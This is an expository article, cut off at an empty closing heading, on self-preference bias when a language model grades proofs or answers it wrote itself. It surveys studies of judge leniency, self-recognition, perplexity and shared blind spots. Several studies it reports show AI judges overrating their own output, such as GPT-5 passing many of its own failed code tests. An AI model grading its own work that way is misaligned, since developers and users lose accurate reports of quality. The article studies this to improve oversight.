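# Self-grading bias when one language model both writes and judges proofs

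## How proofs are graded, and the two roles a model can play

Self-grading bias is the error that arises when a language model grades a mathematical proof it wrote itself. Language models now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Developers also use them to check proofs, because there are far more than people can read, and often one model does both jobs. The grades help determine which proofs users see, how models rank in published comparisons, and what kind of proof a model learns to write during training.

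### Proofs in prose

A natural-language proof is an argument in words and formulas from a problem's assumptions to its claim, where each step follows from an earlier step, a definition or a known theorem. Writers often leave steps out, for example by writing "by symmetry" and trusting the reader to supply the missing lines, so whether a proof is complete depends partly on what a competent reader can fill in. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists it unless compelled. A mathematician who anticipates objections while writing plays both roles.

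For years developers trained models on problems with a short final answer, since a simple program can compare the answer with the right one. This method does not work for proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives two competition problems as examples. One, from the 2025 US olympiad, fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every sufficiently large odd n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n exceed d. This problem has no final answer to compare. The other, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a stays constant once n is large enough. The answer is a = b = 1, and a solver who tries a few small pairs and guesses will probably find it. An answer checker gives full credit to that guess, and also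 to a solution whose two mistakes happen to cancel.

Human graders work from a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues reproduce one for another problem from the 2025 US olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to its simplest case and two for a counting argument that forces two related polynomials to have a zero coefficient in the same place. It gives two more for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and the last two for proving that no such polynomial can have only distinct real roots. A solution that stops after the counting argument earns at most three of the seven points, and one with a flawed final lemma at most five. The grader therefore has to find an error and judge how much of the argument it invalidates.

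Experts grade proofs well but slowly. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their working culture, and that the attention available for this is strictly limited. They were responding to OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written manuscripts on October 6, 2026. OpenAI says its models worked for about three hours on each result. A reader can accept DeMillo and Lipton's point about attention without sharing their view that the release pollutes mathematics.

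Software can also check a proof if somebody first rewrites it in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can verify every step down to the basic rules of logic. This rewriting was long the obstacle. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years, whereas in 2026 an AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formal checking is now feasible, but it still takes a lot of computation. The Fermat project used six billion output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), according to *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). The much more ordinary papers formalized in *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) took between 11 million and 275 million tokens each. Lean also checks the formal version rather than the prose,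 so an error in the original may go unnoticed if the translation corrects it.

### Generator and verifier

The *generator* is the model that writes a proof. The *verifier*, also called the "grader" or "judge", is the model that reads the proof, lists its errors and scores it. The same model can play both roles, and the prompt determines which one it plays. In that case the generator and verifier have *shared weights*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour.

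Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, describe how a verifier grades olympiad proofs. It receives the problem and a candidate solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and must identify errors in the reasoning and assign a grade from 0 to 7. They call grading with both aids the full setting and grading with neither the blind setting. The difference matters for self-grading because a marking scheme lets the verifier check the proof against someone else's judgement of what matters, while in the blind setting it has only what its own weights contain. For an open problem, nobody can yet write a marking scheme.

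A verifier can reject a sound proof or accept a flawed one. The second mistake, a *false positive*, is usually worse, because a reader or a training run will then treat the flawed proof as good. Counting either mistake requires a *gold label*, a score taken as true because it came from human experts, a known answer or a formal checker.

### How a grade becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its attempts, and in training on proofs, a verifier can supply the reward. In each round, the generator writes several proofs for the same problem, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The verifier scores each proof. The training program then adjusts the weights according to how far each score is from the group's average, making above-average proofs more probable and below-average ones less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted weights.

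This is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The quantity that drives the adjustment is the *advantage* of each proof:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose the verifier gives four proofs 6, 3, 3 and 0. The average is 3 and the standard deviation about 2.1, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first proof more likely and the last one less likely, and does little with the two in the middle. Two other terms in the objective keep each round's change modest. A clip removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

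People cannot do the scoring because training produces too many outputs. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each of about 144,000 questions, or roughly nine million outputs in one pass through the questions. Those questions had answers, but a lab that did the same with proofs would need about nine million graded proofs.

The formula subtracts the average, so only score differences within a group affect training. If every proof gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation.

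### Three errors under one name

People use "self-grading bias" for at least three different errors. A short formula separates two of them and gives the third a place:

score = true quality + judge's leniency + bonus if the proof is the judge's own + noise

It simplifies a regression from *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), which covers language models that judge any kind of text. The full regression uses a third party's score, usually a human's, in place of true quality, and gives each judge its own sensitivity to that quality. Besides the own-work bonus, it includes a smaller one for outputs from the judge's *model family*, meaning models from one developer that share data, methods or a common base model. *Play Favorites* gives an example with invented numbers. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and an own-work bonus of 0.25, and two outputs both have a quality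 of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's output 0.4 and its own 0.65.

*Leniency* is a judge's tendency to score every proof too high, whoever wrote it. Leniency alone can leave a ranking intact, because adding a point to every score doesn't change the order. Scores of 7, 4, 4 and 1 give the same advantages as 6, 3, 3 and 0. But a judge lenient enough to give all four proofs the maximum score of 7 erases the ranking and the training signal. Leniency also does harm when a fixed pass mark decides what counts as proved.

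*Self-preference* is the extra score a judge gives its own output over what it would give output of equal quality from another source. It is hard to measure mainly because quality must be held equal. Subtracting the judge's scores for other models' proofs from its scores for its own cancels the judge's general leniency, but leaves self-preference mixed with any real difference in quality. A model that writes better proofs than its rivals will then look biased even if its scores are accurate. Comparing the judge's scores with a human's on the judge's own proofs cancels quality, if the human is accurate, but leaves self-preference mixed with leniency. For this reason, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fit their regression to both comparisons at once. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also controls for quality, by subtracting gold judgments from the scores a judge gives its own responses.

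The formula also implies that a fixed own-work bonus cancels in GRPO training, just as leniency does. Every proof in a group comes from the same generator, so if that model is also the judge, every proof receives the same bonus. The bonus would not cancel if it varied from proof to proof, for example if it were larger for the phrasing most typical of the model.

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the generator makes and the verifier fails to notice. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, warns that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss many of those its own generator tends to make. This can happen without an own-work bonus, since the verifier would miss the same error in anybody's proof. Suppose that in one out of ten proofs it writes, a model exchanges a limit and an integral without checking the conditions that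 allow it. As verifier, it passes this step every time, in its own proofs and in a student's, so its own-work bonus is zero.

A blind spot has to go into the formula's noise term, but unlike noise, it does not average out over repeated readings. If a verifier misses an error 30 per cent of the time, independently on each reading, it will miss the error on all five of five readings about once in 400 cases. Rereading does not help if the verifier misses the error every time.

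*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) uses "blind spot" in a different sense from Han's, and the two are easy to confuse. There, it means that a model fails to correct an error in its own output but corrects the same error in text from an outside source. A shared blind spot, by contrast, does not depend on who wrote the text.

### Joining the roles and parting them

Generator and verifier can be the same thing or have almost nothing in common, with many arrangements in between. From the closest to the most distant:

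1. Same conversation. The model writes a proof and then grades it with its whole train of reasoning still in view. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, an open-source system for research-level proofs, call the resulting problem context contamination.

2. Fresh context. The verifier works in a new conversation and sees only the problem and the finished proof, as in QED's design. If the weights are the same, any mathematical misconception in them is still there.

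3. Earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. The verifier stays fixed at that point while the generator goes on changing. DeepSeek used a close relative of this in Shao, Luo and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), where the generator's training starts from the verifier's weights.

4. Separate fine-tunes of one base. Developers take a base model, the product of the initial training on general text, and train one copy further to write proofs and another to grade them. Both copies inherit whatever the base model got wrong.

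5. Another developer's model. The own-work bonus is now zero by definition, and so is the family bonus. Overlap probably remains all the same, because developers draw on much of the same public mathematics.

6. A jury, meaning several different judge models whose scores somebody combines. The rule for combining them matters. An average can outvote the one judge that found the error, while *pessimistic aggregation* takes the lowest score, so that one objection is enough to reject a proof (including, sometimes, a sound one). An error that every juror misses gets through under either rule.

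7. A human expert or a formal checker. Neither shares any weights with the generator, and both cost far more per proof.

The list is ordered by how much the two roles share, not by grading accuracy. A weak model from another developer may overlook errors that a fresh copy of the generator would catch.

Researchers disagree about how separate the two roles need to be. Some argue that language models favour their own output because it is their own, so an independent judge needs to confirm any grade a model gives its own proof. Others argue that most of this apparent favouritism comes from the output's real quality or from the judge's low uncertainty about text that resembles its own, and that little remains after controlling for both. A third view, which Shao and colleagues put into practice, is that one model can learn both to write proofs and to grade them strictly, and that each skill improves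 the other if training rewards accurate grading.

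## The case that language models favour their own output

The evidence that language models favour their own work comes from tasks other than proof, mainly news summaries, chat replies, medical advice and program code. Proponents argue that a judge favours its own text even without being told who wrote it, but they disagree about the cause. Some think the judge recognises its own writing. Others think it favours any text it finds easy to predict, and that its own text is usually the easiest.

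### Recognising one's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether a judge favours a text because it wrote it, or whether authorship and preference merely coincide. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections, then showed each model its own summary beside another of the same article. One prompt asked the model to pick the better summary, and another asked it to pick the one it had written. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because models often favour a position on the page, they asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries. Swapping reversed GPT-4's choice a quarter of the time and Llama 2's 89 per cent of the time.

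GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models. Recognition depended heavily on having two texts to compare. When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, its average confidence that it was the author was about 4 per cent for its own summaries and nearly 20 per cent for Llama 2's. A proof grader often sees one proof at a time, so this weaker result may be more relevant to proofs.

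In pairwise comparisons, all three models preferred their own summaries. That alone is weak evidence of bias, since GPT-4 may write better summaries. But if two judges assess quality accurately, the rates at which each prefers its own summary to the other's should add up to one, because only one summary in each pair can be better. The rates added up to more than one, so on some articles both judges preferred their own. In the conference version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues also hired 20 people with humanities degrees, who made 900 comparisons. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57 per cent of the time and to Llama 2's 63 per cent, much narrower margins than GPT-4 gave itself.

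In their central experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify which summary the model had written, then measured how this changed the models' preference for their own text. They trained some versions on a handful of examples and others on 500. After 500 examples, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90 per cent of the time. Across all versions, the preference score rose roughly linearly with the recognition score, and training on one news collection had the same effect on the other.

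They read the link between self-recognition and self-preference as causal, and they tried to rule out two other explanations. One was that training had made the models write better summaries, which any judge would rightly prefer, but judges slightly preferred the old summaries to the new ones. The other was that any fine-tuning raises self-preference. To test this, they trained further versions to say which summary was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read, and others to always answer "1" or answer at random. Self-preference was related to self-recognition in the same way in these versions, whatever the training task. Finally, they put author labels on the summaries and swapped them. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either.

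One weakness in the argument is that fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices generally, and both scores measure confidence. If a model answers both questions by looking at the same surface feature, such as length, training that makes it more decisive would move both scores together, even if the model recognised nothing in the ordinary sense. Panickssery and colleagues reply that if a model uses length to identify its own text, then length is how its recognition works, not a rival explanation. They concede that their experiments support the causal claim without fully establishing it. They also note that they showed a link between a model's general ability to recognise its own text and its general preference for that text, which does not show that a judge favours a particular text because it has identified it as its own.

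### Preferring the familiar

A judge could favour its own text without any sign of who wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. If a text has N tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

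perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) ÷ N)

If a model assigned every token in a text a probability of one half, the text would have a perplexity of 2, and at one tenth the perplexity would be 10. A model writes by choosing probable tokens, so its own text usually has a low perplexity under that model.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured the bias, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Their measure compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

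bias = (agreement when people prefer the judge's reply) − (agreement when people prefer the other reply)

When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5 per cent. When people preferred the other model's reply, it agreed in only 118 of 278, or 42.5 per cent. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. Some of the others had gaps near zero, and three had negative gaps, meaning that they undervalued their own replies. Part of GPT-4's gap may reflect the quality of its replies rather than bias. People preferred its reply in nearly nine pairs out of ten, and a single voter's choice is noisy, so some of the 278 votes against GPT-4 were probably mistakes that a good judge would not repeat.

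Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity for the judge. Four of the six models favoured the less surprising reply more strongly than human voters did. At a given difference in perplexity, each of these four chose its own reply about as often as it would have chosen another model's. They conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text.

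The researchers could not test the perplexity explanation on GPT-4, the model with by far the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities or GPT-3.5's. They added several Llama models, whose judgements also followed perplexity more closely than people's did. But the data held no human votes on those models' own replies, so the researchers could not compare how the models judged their own text and other text.

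### Where the two explanations part

Both explanations predict that a judge will favour its own untouched text. They differ on texts where authorship and familiarity come apart.

| What the judge sees | If recognition causes the preference | If low perplexity causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, reworded by someone else | The preference fades once the rewording removes the cues to authorship | The preference fades only as far as the rewording makes the text less predictable |
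| A text with a false author label | The score follows the label | The score stays about the same, because the wording has not changed |
| A text by a sibling model, from the same developer | No bonus, unless the judge takes the text for its own | A bonus nearly as large as for its own text, because siblings tend to find each other's text predictable |

Panickssery and colleagues proposed the rewording test. It separates the explanations only if the experimenter measures both recognition and perplexity afterwards, since most rewording will change both. A label test can show that a judge uses authorship information it is given, but not that it works out authorship from the text.

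### Holding quality equal

Human votes are expensive, and the models in these early studies are now old. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models without human votes. The models answered 100 everyday prompts, and two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 replies from 0 to 10. Two replies to the same prompt counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then chose between its own reply and an equally good one twice, with the order swapped, and this counted as self-preference only if it picked its own reply both times. Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge picked a designated reply both times when other models had written both replies.

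Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply in 74.1 per cent of equal pairs against a baseline of 43.4, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2, a bias of −0.229. Several of the models that favoured themselves could still pick the better reply when the gap in quality was wide. Skill at judging therefore doesn't rule out the bias, but the results don't show that language models in general prefer their own replies.

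Yang and colleagues' measure of equal quality is rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same reply, about twice the margin that defines an equal pair. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the hardest cases into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic pairing 79.8 per cent of the time. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues intend. It counts each outside pair twice, once with each reply as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for inconsistent verdicts and for favouring a position, but not for preferences about the replies themselves. A judge that favours long replies, and also writes them, would beat the baseline even if authorship played no part.

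A medical study avoids the matching problem by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising physicians to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. All eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question, without authors' names and in random order. For each answer,

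rank bias = (average rank from the seven outside judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Writing excellent answers does not raise the number, because the other judges rank the same answers.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its size did not follow the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its competitors, but the other judges also put it first, and its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8 per cent of competitors, which was still higher than the other judges ranked it. Removing the marking criteria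 left the average at 1.26 places. In 200 multi-turn consultations with a simulated patient, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Ranking inflates these figures slightly. When a judge moves its own answer up a place, another answer moves down, so the outside judges' bias towards their own answers makes other models' answers look worse. With eight answers, this effect accounts for one eighth of the measured average, which leaves a bias of about 1.07 places. A larger doubt is that the outside panel consists entirely of other language models. If a model has a distinctive and correct view of what a good medical answer contains, it will write answers that fit that view and rank them highly, and the panel's disagreement will be measured as bias. Only experts could settle this, and Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physicians' review.

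### Answers that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judging with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria similar to the marking scheme for an olympiad problem. They used criteria that a computer can check, taken from two benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass. Twelve models wrote answers, and the same twelve judged every answer one criterion at a time. For the criteria that an answer had failed, Pombal and colleagues measured how often the judge passed it anyway, which is called the false positive rate when grading proofs. They divided each judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from other developers' models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

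On the programming problems, GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged that they had passed 128 of them, or 38 per cent. For programs from other developers the figure was about 1.9 per cent, a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. Its leniency towards itself had little effect on this figure because its own failures were rare. The open model gpt-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, had a ratio of 6. The other ten judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2, and on IFEval most ratios were only slightly above 1.

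Pombal and colleagues checked in two ways whether GPT-5 favoured its own programs only because a strong programmer makes subtle mistakes that any judge would overlook. They first grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges had judged them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the harder groups and fell to zero only in the group that the judges found easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times more likely to pass its own program than the rival's.

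These controls equalise the tests but not the errors, so the ratio probably reflects both self-preference and errors that writer and judge share, such as a misreading of the problem that GPT-5 repeats as judge. The model gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 9 when it judged GPT-5's failed tests and 6 when it judged its own. This points to shared errors, because a bonus for recognised authorship should be largest for a model's own work, while the effect of shared errors could be larger for another model's work.

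The bias also appeared on tasks where no program could check the answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a five-model panel did, after adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness. The two Llama judges undervalued their own answers on HealthBench but overvalued them on the programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same reversal, with a ratio of 1.78 on code and 0.93 on the medical conversations. Whether a model favours itself seems to depend on both the model and the task.

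Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on the nine judges whose internal probabilities they could read. They asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it claimed and 0.72 for those it did not, which favours recognition. They then compared only texts with low perplexity for the judge. If perplexity were the whole cause, judges would treat their own and other texts alike in this comparison, but the ratio was still 1.48. On the other two tasks the differences were much smaller, and on IFEval the low-perplexity ratio fell to 0.94. The tests again left out GPT-5, which had the largest bias, because its probabilities are not public. A judge may also be more likely to claim a program that looks correct, so its claim of authorship could result from a favourable verdict rather than cause it.

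### True and false labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each chose 20 sentences from a fixed pool of 200 as ingredients for a story, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, five times the rate expected by chance.

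The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Seven gave their own selections higher averages, mostly because some models chose better ingredients, which other judges also scored higher. Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for each selector's quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The remaining own-work bonus was +0.003, effectively zero.

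Next they labelled the selections "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were false. They paired each judge's own selections with selections by others that it had scored about equally when it judged them blind. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them scored above their unlabelled level under the "own" label and below it under the "other" label. True authorship had no effect, but that result is nearly automatic because the selections were matched on blind scores.

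Chae and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten into a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1, so it does not simply add a fixed amount to every score.

The recognition account predicts the label result, which the perplexity account cannot explain because the text stays the same. Chae and colleagues argue that the blind result also counts against the perplexity account, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That inference is weaker because all the sentences came from one pool. The wording was therefore no more familiar to the model that chose it, and the experiment removed most of what the perplexity account relies on.

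In the medical study, by contrast, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, when Ansari and colleagues named the author of every answer to 200 of their questions. The difference may lie in the kind of label. "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, whereas a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol does so only if the model identifies itself by that name. The medical judges also saw eight full answers, and the label may have added little to the clues in their style and formatting.

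Evidence on sibling models fits the perplexity account better. In Pombal and colleagues' study, most judges overrated output from their own family's models as well as their own. In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, though that figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for the same pattern in panels where no judge scores its own output. Familiarity would explain a bias towards the same family, but so would shared errors or shared standards for a good answer.

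### Tasks with a right answer

None of these studies tested proofs. Only IFEval and LiveCodeBench, in Pombal and colleagues' study, have right answers that a program can check. Medical questions often have right answers too, but the two medical comparisons measured judges against other models rather than an answer key. Summaries, chat replies, story ingredients and research proposals have no single right answer, so a judge's preference for its own version may be a matter of taste, and nobody can show that it is an error.

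A prose proof, like a solution to the programming problems, either establishes its claim or does not. In both cases, the judge has to find a failure by reading and cannot run anything. But a LiveCodeBench judge receives one test at a time, while a proof verifier has to find the faulty step itself, usually among many sound ones. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is therefore the most worrying figure for proofs, but also the hardest to apply to them, because it comes from one judge on one task.

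*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses problems with known solutions, including mathematics problems, to examine how much of the measured self-preference reflects better answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about answers that are hard to assess. If that is right, measured self-preference could be large on proofs, where errors are hard to find, even if judges give little extra credit to answers for being their own.

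## The case that the preference is mostly quality or uncertainty

Sceptics accept that language models often choose their own answers but doubt that authorship is usually the reason. A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better. It may use a different range of scores from the human graders it is compared with. Or it may guess because it can't tell which answer is right.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for judges that favour their own answers. They compared six models' win rates under language-model and human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 per cent higher. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too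 little data to determine whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled experiment would be hard because one model's answer cannot easily be rewritten in another model's style without changing its quality.

### Better answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* deals with quality by using questions with checkable answers. The questions come from MATH500 (500 competition problems with short answers), MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and MBPP+ (programming tasks). Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponent models, including GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders, without model names, and could declare a tie.

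Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55 per cent of comparisons and Llama 3.2 3B in 8 per cent. Stronger models were also better judges. Among mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct one 92 per cent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 52 per cent. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason.

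The 97 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. When a strong model faces mostly weak opponents and only one answer in a pair is correct, that answer is nearly always the strong model's, so a judge that always chose its own answer would score almost as well. The cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right are more informative. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86 per cent of these cases on mathematics, 73 per cent on MMLU and 63 per cent on programming. On mathematics and MMLU, this rate tended to be higher for models that solved more problems.

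The 86 per cent is an average over the seven opponents. The rate was 53 per cent against GPT-4o, 50 per cent against Mistral Small and 100 per cent against each of the other five. The 100 per cent rates probably come from very few problems, since a weak model seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong.

These judges also had to answer with a single token. When they could reason before giving a verdict, the rate at which they preferred their own wrong answers on mathematics fell from 71 to 56 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 57 to 19 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. A verifier that reads a proof at length is closer to the judges that could reason first.

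Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* uses the combined verdict of three outside models as its gold judgment. These were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The method assumes that a judge prefers its own answer with probability

P(own answer wins) = σ(δ + b)

where δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge has b = 0. The measure of bias is therefore a difference between two win rates:

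bias score = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the gold judges give those answers)

On a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B slightly undervalued its own answers when judging them against Llama 3.1 70B's. It gave them a 52.3 per cent win rate, while the gold judges gave them 54.5 per cent. Llama gave them 50.0 per cent, so it overvalued its own answers. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would seem to favour itself, because it rated its answers higher than Llama did.

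After this correction, the remaining bias depended heavily on model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and the 14B version by 2.1. Between two untuned Llama 3.1 models, the 8B model overrated itself by 21.6 points and the 70B model by 0.4. For large models, the remaining bias is about as big as the error in the gold standard. When human annotators compared answers from three pairs of models, their overall win rates differed from the gold judges' by 1.5 to 3 points, and the annotators agreed with the gold judges on 74 per cent of individual comparisons.

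The small models' high bias scores may not show favouritism either. Llama 3.1 8B gave itself 49.5 per cent of the wins against the 70B model, while the gold judges gave it 27.9 per cent. A judge that picked winners at random would get nearly the same bias score.

This also weakens the study's evidence on writing style. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a uniform, "attractive" style, and the 8B model's bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They concluded that style contributes to the bias. But the 8B model's win rate in its own judgments barely changed, from 49.5 to 49.8 per cent. The score fell because its win rate with the gold judges rose from 30.8 to 42.6 per cent. The rewriting seems to have narrowed the difference in quality between the answers, and the 8B model may have been guessing throughout.

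### Judges with different scales

A judge that can tell good answers from bad ones may still look biased if its scores span a narrower range than people's. Suppose that people score a strong model's answers 0.9 and a weak model's 0.5, and that the weak model, as judge, gives every answer 0.5 plus half the human score. It then scores the strong model's answers 0.95 and its own 0.75. It has ranked the answers correctly, but overrated its own by 0.25 and the other model's by only 0.05. Subtracting the human scores makes this look like self-preference, even though the judge applied the same rule to both models.

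The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounts for this by estimating such a rule for each judge. In the example, the judge's baseline is 0.5, its sensitivity to the human score is 0.5, and its own-work bonus is zero because its answer scores no higher than the rule predicts. The regression also accounts for judges being more generous on some criteria, such as helpfulness, than on others.

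Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted the regression to nine models that both wrote and judged answers to 596 prompts, 5,364 answers in all. Three trained annotators scored each answer. In the raw averages, Claude v2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both seemed to favour their own answers. The regression reduced Claude v2's bonus almost to zero, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept positive ones. Llama 3 8B had a negative bonus, mainly because it graded its own answers harshly on faithfulness to the source.

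The surviving bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size, so a bonus could change their order. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had larger bonuses on logical correctness, the criterion closest to grading a proof. The main findings held when the researchers controlled for answer length, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

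Judges that hardly distinguish between answers can distort a study's results. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, the bonus judges gave their own work was +0.181 before the researchers removed Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the two judges whose scores varied least between answers. Their regression accounted for differences in how strict the judges were, but not in how much their scores varied with quality. A judge whose scores vary little will then seem to overrate weak work, including its own if that is weak.

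Controlling for scale is only as reliable as the human scores. If they are noisy, the regression underestimates how closely the judge follows quality. Good answers then get higher scores than the regression predicts, and if the judge wrote many of them, the difference inflates the estimated bonus it gives its own work. This could have happened here, because the annotators' agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81 per cent of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human scores can inflate the estimates. They also assume that people and judges share other preferences, such as for a certain length or style.

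### Judges that cannot tell

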